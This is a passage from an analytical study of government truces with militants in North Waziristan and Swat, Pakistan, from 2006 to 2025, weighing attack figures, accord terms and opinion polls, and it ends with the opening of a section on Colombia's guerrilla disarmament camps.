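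The American and NATO figures all show increases in attacks, but they count different things from different dates. In late September 2006, American officers spoke of a threefold rise. Fox News' *U.S.: Attacks Along Afghan-Pakistan Border Increased After Truce* measures this rise from July, while VOA, the American state broadcaster, measures it from September. Officers gave higher figures the following January, in Associated Press' *U.S. officials say Taliban attacks have surged* (2007).

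| Date of statement | What officials counted | Increase | Measured from | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | Attacks in eastern Afghan provinces | Threefold | 31 July 2006 | Fox News |
| September 2006 | Attacks in eastern Afghanistan | Threefold | 5 September 2006 | VOA |
| November 2006 | Security incidents in Paktika and Khost provinces | 70% and 50% | "Past few months" | International Crisis Group |
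| January 2007 | Attacks in the border area | 300% | 5 September 2006 | Associated Press |
| July 2007 | Attacks along the border in June 2007 | Doubled | June 2006 | Dawn |

The September figures are the least reliable. An increase measured from 31 July includes five weeks before the accord, though the ceasefire was already in force, while one measured from 5 September covers only three weeks. News Sniffer's copy of a BBC report, *Afghan attacks up despite truce*, quotes a military spokesman who said more cautiously that attacks had doubled in some cases and tripled in others. The January figure is the "fourfold" increase that the Washington Times (2007) reported from the same week, so the two are not separate findings.

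Violence in Afghanistan was also rising well before the truce. According to the United Nations (2006), security incidents across the country rose from fewer than 300 a month at the end of March 2006 to nearly 500 a month afterwards. Some of the later increase near the border would probably have happened without the deal in Pakistan.

Two comparisons partly avoid this problem. In November 2006 the NATO-led force told a UN Security Council mission that armed clashes across Afghanistan had decreased in October and November. It also told the mission of the increases in Paktika and Khost, which border North Waziristan. The periods may not match exactly, but the border provinces seem to have gone against the national trend. The other comparison, between June 2006 and June 2007, covers the same season, and nearly all of June 2006 fell before the ceasefire. Major-General David Rodriguez, the American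 commander who gave that figure, added that attacks were decreasing again in July 2007 because Pakistan's army had resumed operations.

A doubling over a year is therefore a safer estimate than the threefold and fourfold figures. The truce can account for only part of the increase, because Rodriguez's count covers the whole frontier, not just the stretch beside North Waziristan. American officers also had an interest in getting Pakistan's army to fight. In December 2006 International Crisis Group urged Western governments to publish NATO's monthly figures on incursions, which would have made both sides' claims easier to check.

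There is also direct evidence that men from North Waziristan were fighting in Afghanistan. In October 2006 Pakistani newspapers reported that the bodies of local militants were coming home from there, and one militant told Reuters that his side supported the jihad across the border. That month NATO's top commander, General James Jones, said early signs pointed to more cross-border movement since the signing.

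Western governments had not opposed the accord at first. Musharraf persuaded President George W. Bush to approve it during a visit to Washington in 2006. David Richards, the British general commanding NATO's force in Afghanistan, hoped it might "set an example". In October his troops left Musa Qala, a district in southern Afghanistan, under a comparable arrangement with local elders.

### Al-Qaeda's haven and the 2007 estimate

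In a summary released in July 2007, the American intelligence agencies jointly assessed that al-Qaeda had "protected or regenerated" key parts of its ability to attack the United States. They listed three: a safe haven in FATA, operational lieutenants and the top leadership (reproduced in CSIS Library, 2007). At a briefing on the day of the summary's release, Bush's homeland security adviser, Fran Townsend, said that the accord had not worked for Pakistan or the United States (White House, 2007).

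The dates do not support critics' claim that the assessment proved the accord had created the haven. Edward Gistaro, the assessment's main author, told reporters that the haven had become more secure over the previous 18 to 24 months, according to DeYoung and Pincus (2007), in *Al-Qaeda's Gains Keep U.S. at Risk, Report Says*. By that estimate, the improvement began between July 2005 and January 2006, at least eight months before the accord. Arab fighters had been in North Waziristan for much longer. The Carnegie Endowment (2014), an American research institute, traces their association with the Afghan commander Jalaluddin Haqqani, whose network was based there, to the mid-1980s.

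A week later, Congressman Duncan Hunter criticised the accord to Gistaro, arguing that al-Qaeda had its haven because Pakistan had withdrawn its forces in return for vague assurances. In the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Implications of the National Intelligence Estimate Regarding Al Qaeda* (2010), Gistaro gives other reasons why Pakistani troops could not easily reach the group: the terrain was barren and hostile, and the population had never been under Islamabad's control and sympathised with al-Qaeda. Some American officials also thought the focus on the tribal areas was misleading and told reporters that the group had strongholds all over the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Al Qaeda said to operate across Pakistan* (2007).

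The accord probably made the haven safer, since it ended the Pakistani army's raids and air strikes. But al-Qaeda kept strengthening its position after the accord collapsed. According to Dawn, Gistaro reported in 2008 that al-Qaeda was doing so by deepening its alliances with Pakistani militants and pushing government authority out of the area.

### The Red Mosque and the collapse

The accord ended because of a fight at the Red Mosque in central Islamabad. Armed Islamists had made the mosque their base and sent out squads to enforce their own version of religious law. In July 2007 the security forces besieged it, and commandos stormed it on 10 July, killing its deputy leader, Abdul Rashid Ghazi, and many of his followers. Within days the insurgents in North Waziristan declared the accord over. According to Ehsan, the army entered the area the same day.

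The accord did not cover Islamabad, but the militants regarded the attack on the mosque there as an attack on their own cause and abandoned their local promise not to shoot at soldiers. The government was ready for the break and may have welcomed it, as Ehsan's remarks about avoiding blame suggest. The United States was also pressing Musharraf to act.

By early November, suicide attacks, roadside bombs and rockets had killed more than 700 civilians and soldiers, and insurgency had spread through parts of the North-West Frontier Province. These deaths occurred over a much wider area than North Waziristan, so they cannot be compared directly with the pre-accord rate of 42 a month. No one can tell how many of the attackers had trained in the agency during the truce, although Ehsan thought the militants had used the time to train.

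### The renewal of February 2008

On 17 February 2008, the day before a general election, the government renewed the accord. The Jamestown Foundation's *Reviving the North Waziristan Peace Accord May Stabilize Tribal Pakistan* describes two changes. The new version involved 286 elders from all the sub-clans of the two main local peoples, the Utmanzai Wazirs and the Daurs, and it covered the whole agency. The first had applied mostly around Miramshah, where Gul Bahadur was dominant. The renewal added Mir Ali, where many of the foreign militants lived and where an American drone had killed Abu Laith al-Libbi, a senior al-Qaeda commander, three weeks earlier.

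The list of elders was broader, but the same groups were still armed. Gul Bahadur's representatives attended the assembly and endorsed its decision. Long War Journal's *Pakistani Army rejects North Waziristan operation* describes the deal of early 2008 as one between the army and the militant leaders Gul Bahadur, Noor and Haqqani. According to Dawn's *Peace deal ends*, the terms again barred the Taliban from setting up a parallel government or attacking the security forces.

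This truce lasted about sixteen months, longer than the first. It broke down at the end of June 2009, when militants ambushed troops in North Waziristan. The militants said they were retaliating for the army's attacks in both agencies, according to the Washington Times (2009). The army was then preparing to invade the Mehsud territory to the south, the base of the TTP, and was in no position to fight a second war on its supply route.

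Within a few months the government had apparently come to terms with Gul Bahadur again. A Pakistani newspaper, translated by Long War Journal (2009), reported a three-point agreement reached after a month of secret negotiations. The government would release Taliban prisoners, and Gul Bahadur would stay neutral while the army's convoys passed through on their way to fight the Mehsuds. The report rests on one newspaper, but it is consistent with what followed. The army invaded South Waziristan that October without launching a comparable offensive in the north, which it put off for almost five more years.

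### Restraint at Afghanistan's expense?

The strongest evidence that the militants meant to redirect the war is the account of Mullah Dadullah, a senior Afghan Taliban commander. He told a Pakistani journalist in September 2006 that he had visited the Waziristans to urge local militants to stop fighting Pakistan's army. He had argued that this fight served America and that they should attack the Western armies in Afghanistan instead. Dadullah may have exaggerated his influence, but his account matches that summer's ceasefire and what Gul Bahadur's men did afterwards.

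It is harder to show that Pakistan intended this result. The accord prohibited crossing the border to fight, and Musharraf had good domestic reasons to stop a costly and unpopular campaign. However, RFE/RL notes that some in the army saw the Taliban as a useful counterweight to the Afghan government. *The Waziristan Accord* (Leventis, 2007) argues that such agreements would keep failing unless Pakistan substantially changed its regional policies.

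*Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens* (Arsenault and Bacon, 2014) classifies havens separately for each group they shelter, by whether the host government wants to remove that group and whether it can. North Waziristan sheltered several groups. Pakistan wanted to remove the militants attacking its soldiers but could not defeat them. It had much less desire to remove the Haqqani network, which fought in Afghanistan and, according to Long War Journal, had the backing of Pakistan's army and intelligence service. A government in that position will punish attacks on its own troops but tolerate attacks on its neighbour's troops.

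On balance, the truces led militants to show restraint toward Pakistan, partly to Afghanistan's detriment. This is clearer for Gul Bahadur's neutrality from 2009 than for the written accord of 2006. But Pakistan did not get all the restraint it sought. Gistaro said in 2008 that militant groups whose main target was the coalition in Afghanistan also sheltered al-Qaeda and helped with attacks inside Pakistan. A commander could keep his own men from firing on the army while militants he sheltered prepared bombs for Pakistani cities.

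### The 2014 offensive and after

In June 2014, a week after TTP and Uzbek fighters attacked Karachi's airport, the army finally launched a general offensive in North Waziristan. Hundreds of thousands of residents fled. Many militants escaped into Afghanistan, including the fighters of Gul Bahadur, whose understanding with the army was now over.

His group has since fought Pakistan from Afghanistan. In March 2024 Pakistan blamed it for an attack on an army post at Mir Ali that killed seven soldiers, and two days later bombed what it said were the group's hideouts in Afghanistan. A year later a faction linked to the group claimed an assault on the army's cantonment in Bannu, just outside North Waziristan, in which at least 18 people died. The Afghan Taliban, back in power since 2021, denied sheltering such fighters. Pakistan's ambassador in Washington had similarly denied in 2007 that there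 were any havens in FATA.

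## Swat, Pakistan: the deals of 2008–2009 and the truce of 2021–2022

Swat is a mountain valley about 150 miles from Islamabad that was once popular with tourists and skiers. Unlike Waziristan, it had police, ordinary courts and elected members of the provincial assembly. Its militants wanted Islamic courts, which the government could grant by passing a law. Provincial governments made three deals with them between 2007 and 2009. In the third, the government promised the courts, but ten weeks later the army was at war with the militants again.

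### The demand for Islamic courts

Until 1969 Swat was a princely state ruled by the Wali. His courts were quick and cheap, and he often heard cases himself. Fleischner (2011), in *Governance and Militancy in Pakistan's Swat Valley*, points out that this system was less Islamic than people now believe, since the *qazis*, or Islamic judges, ranked below the Wali's administrators. After Pakistan took over, a land dispute could last 8 to 12 years. Many residents missed the Wali's courts, and local Islamists told them that Sharia, or Islamic law, would be faster and fairer than the state's courts.

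Around 1990, Sufi Muhammad, a cleric from neighbouring Dir, built a movement on this promise called Tehrik-e-Nifaz-e-Shariat-e-Mohammadi (TNSM), the Movement for the Enforcement of Islamic Law. In 1994 his followers seized government offices and the airport in Swat. Paramilitary troops put down the revolt, but the government then issued a regulation that introduced Sharia in name. According to International Crisis Group's *Pakistan* (2013), it mainly renamed the judges *qazis*. Sufi Muhammad kept campaigning, and in 1999 a second regulation required judges to consult clerics. The Center for Research and Security Studies' *Swat Deal and Implication for The Rest of Pakistan*, written in early 2009, says neither regulation really took effect, partly because the two sides could not agree on who the judges should be.

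Accounts differ on how many people wanted these courts. International Crisis Group finds little evidence of overwhelming demand and describes a revolt by the local elite. Until the 1990s, officials and large landowners controlled the jirgas that heard most cases. When Pakistan's higher courts abolished that system, those who lost power backed Sufi Muhammad. Local lawyers told the organisation that litigants given a choice between a jirga and a court nearly always chose the court. In February 2008 the Awami National Party (ANP), a secular Pashtun party, won all seven of Swat's seats in the provincial assembly.

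However, lawyers have an interest in defending ordinary courts, and a vote for a secular party does not show what the voter thinks of judges. Pew Research Center's *Pakistani Public Opinion* (2009) reports a national survey from mid-2009 in which 71 percent favoured giving power to religious judges, while only 10 percent viewed the Taliban favourably. Many Pakistanis evidently wanted Islamic courts but did not want the militants to run them.

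### Fazlullah and the first deal

Sufi Muhammad sent thousands of poorly trained young men to fight the Americans in Afghanistan in 2001, and Pakistan jailed him when he came back. His son-in-law, Maulana Fazlullah, took over much of the movement and preached on an illegal FM radio station. He promised the poor land, jobs and quick justice. He told women to stay hidden from strangers, and they listened to his broadcasts at home, gave him their jewellery and encouraged their sons to join him.

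Some officials helped Fazlullah. Swat's most senior civil servant attended Friday prayers that he led, according to the Human Rights Commission of Pakistan, as quoted by International Crisis Group. An alliance of religious parties then governed the province, including the JUI-F, which had brokered the Waziristan deals. In May 2007 the provincial government agreed to drop all charges against Fazlullah and let him keep broadcasting, and he agreed to end his campaign against polio vaccination, girls' schools and the state.

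That deal lasted about four months. In July, the month commandos stormed the Red Mosque in Islamabad, militants killed sixteen people in Swat, most of them paramilitary troops. Fazlullah declared the deal over in September and later joined the TTP. The army attacked in the autumn but failed to dislodge him, and in November his men captured Alpuri, the administrative centre of neighbouring Shangla district. The militants were therefore already expanding beyond Swat while fighting the army.

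### The deal of May 2008

After its election victory, the ANP tried again. On 21 May 2008 its ministers signed a 15-point agreement with Fazlullah's aides, including his spokesman, Muslim Khan. Under the terms set out in Dawn's *Swat Taliban renounce militancy*, the government would withdraw its troops in phases, introduce Sharia, drop cases against the Taliban and pay compensation for deaths and damaged homes. The Taliban would stop attacking soldiers and officials, close centres that trained suicide bombers, and allow girls to go to school. A joint committee was to oversee the agreement.

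The first breach came almost at once, when a commander in Peochar, a militant stronghold in Swat, announced that his Sharia court would settle a land dispute that Sunday. Attacks continued through the year, including one on a police station in August that killed twenty people and one on a security convoy in October that killed thirteen. International Crisis Group reports that militants destroyed some 200 schools in the district. In December the militants banned the district's 120,000 female students from attending classes and threatened to bomb any school that taught them.

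Fazlullah's representatives had personally accepted most of the next deal's obligations nine months earlier, in the deal that failed. The government had no new evidence that he would honour them, and its military position was worse. By early 2009 the militants effectively ruled the valley despite a large army deployment, and residents were taking their disputes to them.

### The 14 points of February 2009

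The provincial government turned to Sufi Muhammad, by now out of prison, to restore peace. The resulting accord bears the date 16 February 2009, and PA-X Peace Agreements Database's *Swat Peace Accord* (2009) gives its 14 points:

1. Sharia will apply in Swat and the rest of Malakand division, the group of districts around it.
2. The army will gradually withdraw its forces.
3. The government and the Taliban will exchange prisoners.
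4. The Taliban will recognise the government's authority and cooperate with the police.
5. They will stop attacking barbers and music shops.
6. They will not display weapons in public.
7. They will hand in heavy weapons, such as rocket launchers and mortars.
8. They will not run training camps.
9. They will denounce suicide attacks.
10. Nobody may raise a private militia.
11. The Taliban will cooperate with vaccination against diseases such as polio.
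12. Fazlullah's religious school will become an Islamic university.
13. Only licensed FM radio stations may broadcast.
14. The Taliban will let women work without fear.

The Taliban could keep their rifles as long as they did not carry them openly. The text set no deadline for handing in the heavy weapons and did not say who would collect them or inspect the camps. Unlike the 2008 deal, it did not provide for a joint committee, protect girls' schools or explicitly ban attacks on troops.

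The Swat accord set no boundary for the fighters, whereas the 2006 North Waziristan accord had required militants to stay out of neighbouring districts. It extended Sharia to all of Malakand division, including Buner, Dir and Shangla, so armed men who entered those districts could claim to be implementing it.

According to International Crisis Group, the government also agreed to dismantle all security checkpoints and to require the TNSM's approval before the army moved troops. These terms do not appear in the 14 points, so if they existed, they were side agreements. The public could not check, because the 14 points stayed secret until shortly before the president signed the new law, according to the news report *Swat Valley Militants, Govt Agree to Keep Deal Intact*.

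### A negotiator without fighters

Sufi Muhammad could speak for those demanding Sharia, but he did not command Fazlullah's men. The Taliban had declared only a separate, unilateral ten-day ceasefire. Muslim Khan called it a goodwill gesture and said his fighters would hold their positions, according to the South Asia Terrorism Portal, an Indian-run archive of news on militancy.

A few days later the commissioner of Malakand, Syed Muhammad Javed, announced that the ceasefire was permanent and that the Taliban had endorsed it, but Dawn's *Taliban contest govt's permanent truce* reports that the Taliban disputed this. A source in Peshawar told the newspaper that the Taliban had agreed to take down their checkpoints and stop brandishing weapons, but defended keeping weapons as part of Pashtun culture.

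On 23 February Sufi Muhammad publicly asked the militants to stop their activities (Jan 2009, *Sufi unveils nine-point peace plan*). He was staying in a mosque in Mingora, Swat's main town, with followers who said they would remain until peace returned. Schools had begun to reopen. But his appeal came a week after the accord, which suggests that he had little control over the militants whose conduct he had promised to change.

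Negotiating with Sufi Muhammad still made some sense. He had not criticised Sharia or the aims of his son-in-law, Fazlullah, and his methods were more moderate, so he could have given the Taliban a respectable way to stop fighting. But such a mediator is useful when the commanders have already decided to stop, and the government withdrew its pressure without knowing whether they had.

### The Nizam-e-Adl Regulation

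The legal half of the bargain was the Nizam-e-Adl ("system of justice") Regulation, which the National Assembly passed unanimously on 13 April 2009 and President Asif Ali Zardari signed the same day. South Asia Terrorism Portal's *Text of draft Nizam-e-Adl Regulation 2009* (2009) reproduces the version the provincial government released on 9 March.

Under the draft, a *qazi* had to be a judicial officer whom the state had duly appointed, so the courts did not pass to the Taliban. The government would prefer candidates who had taken a course in Sharia, and cases had to proceed according to Islamic law. Civil cases had a standard time limit of six months and criminal cases four, and the police had fourteen days to submit a complete charge sheet. A judge who received three letters of displeasure for delays in one year could get a black mark on his service record. When the backlog in a senior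 district court passed 150 cases, the government had to open another court.

The enacted law even reduced the formal role of religious advisers. Dawn's *Sharia law enforced in Malakand* (2009) notes that it abolished two advisory posts in the 1999 regulation, whose holders had guided the courts on Sharia. The law also brought back executive magistrates, who could try minor offences. These provisions did more to address complaints about slow justice than to satisfy Fazlullah, who had his own courts and armed men to enforce their verdicts.

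International Crisis Group nevertheless argues that the Regulation in effect ceded the region to the militants. That is a fair description of the whole bargain but not of the legal text. The state lost control because its soldiers and police stopped confronting armed men, which changing the courts did not require. The Center for Research and Security Studies, which called the deal "inescapable", made a similar point in early 2009 when it argued that the government should have introduced the same courts on its own initiative instead of letting Sufi Muhammad take the credit.

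### Buner, Shangla and Dir

Buner lies south of Swat, about 60 miles from Islamabad. Its people had resisted the Taliban before. In 2008 villagers at Shalbandi killed six militants, and the Taliban retaliated with a suicide bombing that killed dozens during a local election, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani Taliban expand influence beyond Swat*.

By 7 April 2009, seven weeks after the accord and six days before the Regulation became law, Taliban fighters from Swat were back in Buner. A local militia fought them with help from the police. Three policemen and two militiamen died, and newspapers reported that about twenty militants did too. Dawn's *Swat Taliban move in to gain foothold in Buner* (2009) reports that Commissioner Javed, together with the deputy leader of the TNSM and a Taliban commander, held several rounds of talks with the fighters' leader on 7 April and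 asked him to leave. The leader replied that the Taliban's high command had ordered his men to stay, and that they would go only after a peace march and a visit connected with the six dead at Shalbandi. The next day the fighters occupied another village, a police post and a school.

On 10 April the Taliban took over the shrine of Pir Baba, a Sufi saint, and burned televisions and paintings. They also moved into the houses of men who had organised the militia. In Dawn's *Taliban move into new Buner areas* (2009), a police officer said his superiors had told him not to interfere. The commissioner's office announced that the Taliban had agreed to leave, but people close to the talks said there was no such agreement and the fighters could go anywhere in Buner.

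Javed, the commissioner, was a poor source on whether the Taliban were keeping their word. Fleischner writes that Javed had close ties to Fazlullah, and the government removed him later that month. A resident told The Washington Times (2009) that people felt betrayed because Javed had assured them that the militants would not come. The militia had stopped fighting after officials negotiated a truce, and then the Taliban moved in.

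The provincial government was slow to see a threat. In the week the Regulation passed, a senior ANP politician, Haji Adeel, said the authorities could do nothing if a tribe invited a religious group to preach. He took the Taliban's restraint in Buner as a sign that they could work within the law. In their sermons there, the Taliban urged young men to train to fight Western forces. CSIS's *Taliban Expansion in Pakistan* mentions reports of rapid recruitment.

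On 19 April Sufi Muhammad told a large crowd in Mingora that democracy was un-Islamic, and he rejected the authority of Pakistan's higher courts, to which the new courts were supposed to be linked. Until then the government had presented him as a man who wanted quicker justice under Pakistan's constitution.

By 23 April, according to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2009), 400 to 500 heavily armed Taliban were moving freely around Buner, a district of nearly 650,000 people. They banned music, ordered men to grow beards, and told girls over seven to wear a burqa. In two days they seized at least 23 vehicles from officials and aid organisations. The police stayed in their barracks, and two platoons of paramilitary reinforcements that had arrived on 22 April did not stop the Taliban.

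Fighters also reportedly entered Shangla, to the east, in late April. On 23 April they attacked paramilitaries in Buner and killed a policeman escorting them. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Muslim Khan then announced that his men were withdrawing voluntarily to Swat. Some may have left, but he made the announcement after Hillary Clinton, the American secretary of state, had accused Pakistan of "abdicating" to the Taliban, and when an army offensive was becoming likely.

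The Taliban had still not disarmed. Police in Buner reported seeing them with advanced weapons, some of a kind that one officer had never seen. On 26 April security forces attacked in Lower Dir, the TNSM's birthplace, west of Swat, and the TNSM suspended its talks with the government (OODA Loop's *Pakistan Swat Valley Peace Agreement Collapsing* (2009)). The offensive in Buner began two days later.

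### The offensive of 2009

In May the army moved into Swat itself, and it had retaken Mingora by the end of the month. The government declared the operation a success after about two months. The army claimed to have killed well over a thousand militants, but reporters had little access to the fighting and could not check the figure. The army's own losses in Swat are hard to separate from those elsewhere. *Pakistan's Own War on Terror* (Fair, 2009) cites an army briefing that reported up to 1,100 deaths among the security forces by June 2009 in all the campaigns against domestic militants.

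Almost three million people fled, according to the International Crisis Group. Fair gives more than three million, including people who had fled fighting in Bajaur and other parts of FATA. The Washington Times (2009) reported that thousands left Buner in the first week, while the government was claiming success. Most people later returned, but some landlords stayed away because the Taliban had seized their land and given it to poorer residents. Fair feared that this had given those residents a lasting reason to support the militants.

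Fazlullah and other leaders escaped the offensive that took the valley from their movement. In October 2012 his men shot Malala Yousafzai, a fifteen-year-old campaigner for girls' education, in Swat. She survived. In November 2013 he became leader of the whole TTP, as *Swat Hardened* (Jaffrelot, 2013) reported at the time. An American drone killed him in Afghanistan in 2018.

Residents suffered further after the state's victory. In 2011, Fleischner writes, the army was illegally holding some 2,500 terrorism suspects, and promised reforms to the ordinary justice system had not happened. International Crisis Group found in 2013 that the army's heavy-handed control of civilian life was making residents resentful.

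The Regulation remained in force after the war. When its high appellate court opened in Swat in January 2011, the chief minister said that the new system had decided 27,000 civil and 39,811 criminal cases. The courts' speed is little evidence of their fairness, and Fleischner saw no sign that the quality of justice would improve. In February 2025 the Provincial Assembly's *Khyber Pakhtunkhwa Shariah Nizam-e-Adl Regulation (Amendment) Act, 2025* let the government extend the terms of the judges' assistants. The 2009 law had abolished that post, so the province must since have restored it.

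### Did the deal help the Taliban expand?

The argument that the deal helped the fighters move into Buner rests on timing and on the state's behaviour. After 16 February the army acted only when attacked, which freed fighters who had been defending Swat to leave for Buner, where the police had orders to let them pass. The promise of Sharia throughout Malakand gave them a pretext to go, and some said openly that they were there to monitor the new system. Buner's militia had driven them out before, but this time officials persuaded it to stop fighting.

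The Taliban's ambitions and their hold on Swat predated the deal. They had captured Alpuri in 2007 without any truce, and by early 2009 the army had failed to defeat them in more than a year of fighting. Without the deal, they might have tried to enter Buner anyway, but they would have had to do so while fighting the army in Swat and against a militia that still expected the state's support. The deal therefore likely made their expansion quicker and easier.

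Fleischner points out that talk of an imminent Taliban march on Islamabad was exaggerated. A few hundred men could overrun Buner's police, but they could not have taken a capital with a large garrison. The damage was still serious, because Buner had kept the Taliban out and lost its ability to do so after officials told its people to trust an agreement.

### The change in public opinion

The second interpretation is that the deal exposed the militants' aims and gave the government the public support it needed to fight them. That support was lacking in March 2009. Cameron-Moore's *Poll shows Pakistanis' conflicted views before Swat* reports a national survey by the International Republican Institute, an American organisation, in which 80 percent of respondents backed the Swat deal and 52 percent opposed using the army against extremists in the north-west. Most said they would support a Taliban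 demand for Sharia in cities such as Karachi and Lahore.

Polls taken after the deal's collapse gave very different results:

| Question | Before | After | Polls by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for a peace deal with extremists | 72% (March 2009) | 46% (July–August 2009) | International Republican Institute |
| Religious extremism is a serious problem | 74% (March 2009) | 90% (July–August 2009) | International Republican Institute |
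| Unfavourable view of the Taliban | 33% (2008) | 70% (May–June 2009) | Pew Research Center |

The first two rows, from the International Republican Institute's *IRI Pakistan Index* (2009), are the best evidence, because the same organisation asked the same questions a few months apart. In the later survey, 69 percent supported the army's fight in Malakand. Pew's comparison covers a longer period, and its sample was disproportionately urban and excluded FATA and unstable parts of the north-west.

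For a third poll, *Pakistani Public Opinion on the Swat Conflict, Afghanistan, and the US*, Ramsay, Kull and colleagues (2009) surveyed 1,000 people between 17 and 28 May. Forty-five percent thought the government had been right to make the Swat deal and 40 percent thought it a mistake, while 69 percent doubted that the Taliban would keep their commitments. Fair contrasts the 45 percent with the 80 percent support in March, but warns that the two organisations worded their questions differently.

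The timing fits the idea that the broken deal changed people's minds, but there are other possible explanations. In early April, television channels showed a video of militants flogging a seventeen-year-old girl in Swat. It caused outrage across the country, though some Pakistanis questioned whether it was authentic. The army also ran a campaign to win support for its offensive, and people often rally behind soldiers once a war has begun. Support for fighting the militants in the north-west had been rising since June 2008, well before the accord.

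The Taliban's move into Buner is central to Fair's explanation. She argues that many people outside the Pashtun areas had been willing to concede territory there if it spared them suicide bombings, but stopped believing the militants would stay where they were when they came closer to Islamabad. The provincial results partly support her. People in Punjab, the populous province next to the capital, were least likely to think the deal had been right, while people in Sindh and Baluchistan, which had seen little of the Pakistani Taliban, were most likely.

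Ijaz Khan, a professor at Peshawar University, made a related argument to RFE/RL (2009). He said the militants' actions in remote Waziristan had been largely hidden from the public, so many Pakistanis could blame the United States for the violence. Swat was more accessible, and its deal was a national political event. When the Taliban broke that deal, people could compare the group's conduct with its public promise.

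Public opinion still had not fully shifted to supporting war. In one poll reported by Inter Press Service, 41 percent supported the offensive and 43 percent favoured dialogue. Respondents may have been more willing to endorse the army when the question did not offer talks as an alternative. Hostility to the Taliban also did not make Pakistanis more favourable to the United States, whose drone strikes remained deeply unpopular.

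Politicians changed course too. The National Assembly had approved the Regulation without a dissenting vote in April, but by mid-May most of the main parties were backing the offensive. The failed deal probably made this easier, since nobody could plausibly say that the government had refused to negotiate. But there is little sign that the government had made the deal in order to expose the Taliban. Its officials were still defending the arrangement after armed men had entered Buner, and the people of Buner and Swat suffered most from its failure.

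### The truce of 2021–2022

The TTP was much weaker by the late 2010s, after the army's offensives in Swat and Waziristan, and most of its fighters were in Afghanistan. Its prospects improved when its allies, the Afghan Taliban, took power there in August 2021 and freed many of its members from prison. Pakistan asked the Afghan Taliban to restrain the group, but they offered to mediate instead.

On 9 November 2021 Pakistan and the TTP began a one-month ceasefire. The TTP refused to extend it in December, accusing the government of breaking promises, including one to release prisoners. A new truce for the Eid holiday in May 2022 lasted longer. Lieutenant-General Faiz Hameed, a former head of Pakistan's main intelligence service, led a delegation to Kabul, and on 2 June the TTP declared an indefinite ceasefire.

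Prisoner releases were again part of the bargaining. Pakistan reportedly agreed to free prisoners including Muslim Khan, the spokesman who had negotiated the 2008 deal in Swat and whom the army had captured in 2009. Accounts at the time conflicted on whether he was already free, but he seems to have remained in Pakistani custody during the talks.

The hardest issue was the TTP's demand that Pakistan reverse the 2018 merger of the Federally Administered Tribal Areas (FATA) into Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, which had extended the country's ordinary courts and police to them. Reversing it would have required a constitutional amendment and restored the separate status under which militants had built up their power in Waziristan. A 57-member jirga of elders and politicians travelled to Kabul in early June 2022 but returned without a breakthrough on the merger. The two sides agreed only to keep the ceasefire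 and consult further over the next three months.

The truce made it easier for fighters to return home, though it did not formally cede a named district. Imran Khan, who was prime minister until April 2022, later defended the idea of resettling TTP fighters and their families in Pakistan. In August 2022 armed men appeared in the hills around Matta, in Swat, and briefly captured a police officer and soldiers. The army called reports of a large Taliban presence exaggerated and said it had seen only a small number of men far from the towns.

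Thousands of residents protested in Swat that summer and autumn, demanding that the state keep the militants out without launching another military operation. In September a roadside bomb in the valley killed Idrees Khan, a former leader of a local anti-Taliban committee, and several others. The next month a gunman attacked a school van in Swat and killed the driver, which drew larger protests. The protests suggest that the experience of 2009 had made people there wary of both the Taliban and the army.

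In September 2022 the TTP was already accusing the government of bad faith, and on 28 November it ended the ceasefire and ordered attacks across the country. Within two weeks the press had obtained a document in which Pakistan's National Counter Terrorism Authority blamed the talks for the increase in attacks and concluded that the TTP had used the talks to increase its numbers. The agency had little reason to invent this conclusion, since it was part of the state that had negotiated the truce, though it may have had an interest in blaming other parts of the government.

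### Violence and local talks since the truce

Militant violence has risen every year since. The Pak Institute for Peace Studies, a research organisation in Islamabad, counted 207 attacks in 2021, 262 in 2022, 306 in 2023, 521 in 2024 and 699 in 2025. The number of people killed rose from 335 in 2021 to 1,034 in 2025. These totals include attacks by groups other than the TTP, notably the separatists of Baluchistan.

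It is also unclear how much the truce contributed to the rise in attacks. Attacks had already increased by about two-fifths in 2021, and most of that year passed before the first ceasefire. The TTP had gained a secure base in Afghanistan and access to weapons that the Americans had left to the former Afghan army, so it would probably have grown stronger even without talks. The truce most likely gave it several months to place men inside Pakistan at less risk, much as the Swat accord had let fighters leave the valley for Buner.

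Pakistan's national government has since rejected further negotiations with the TTP and pressed Kabul to act against it. In October 2025 Pakistani and Afghan forces fought along the border until Qatar and Turkey brokered a ceasefire. Follow-up talks in Istanbul broke down the next month, mainly over Pakistan's demand for firm guarantees that the TTP would not attack from Afghan soil.

Politicians in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa have been more willing to let tribal elders negotiate. In Bajaur, a district of the former FATA, a jirga met TTP commanders several times in the summer of 2025. The elders asked the fighters to return to Afghanistan or, if they insisted on fighting, to fight away from people's homes. They offered neither territory nor a change in the law. The commanders refused, the army attacked in August, and tens of thousands of residents fled.

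## Colombia's disarmament camps and supervised zones, 1989–2017

Colombia gathered several small guerrilla groups in camps to disarm between 1989 and 1994, and did the same with the FARC in 2017, whereas Pakistan mostly let militants stay at home with their weapons. Between those two efforts, Colombia gave paramilitary leaders a zone at Santa Fe de Ralito that was partly a place for talks and partly a refuge from arrest.

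### The camps of 1989–1994

Six groups disarmed in camps during these years, beginning with the M-19. The others were the Popular Liberation Army (EPL), the Workers' Revolutionary Party (PRT), the indigenous movement Quintín Lame, the Socialist Renewal Current (CRS), which had split from the ELN, and the Francisco Garnica Front, a remnant of the EPL. Fundación Ideas para la Paz gives these details:

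| Group | Camp opened | Length | Fighters | Army's position | Outside witnesses | Final accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-19 | March 1989 | 1 year | 900 | Present, but no operations | Socialist International | March 1990 |
| PRT | August 1990 | Nearly 6 months | 200 | Two checkpoints | None listed | January 1991 |
| EPL | August 1990 | 9 months | 2,000 | No patrols in a neutral strip around the camps | Socialist International and Spain's Socialist party | February 1991 |
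| Quintín Lame | March 1991 | 2½ months | 157 | Not stated | World Council of Indigenous Peoples | May 1991 |
| CRS | December 1993 | 5 months | 300 | Not stated | Dutch ambassador, when the talks began | April 1994 |
| Francisco Garnica Front | June 1994 | 16 days | 150 | Not stated | None listed | June 1994 |

The EPL was too large and scattered for one site, so it gathered at several sites in five departments. It posted its own guards around the camps, and neither side could patrol the strip beyond them. The government controlled who entered the PRT's camp and was responsible for the fighters' safety there. The government also gave the EPL and Quintín Lame food and medical care, so they had less need to extort food or money from people living nearby.

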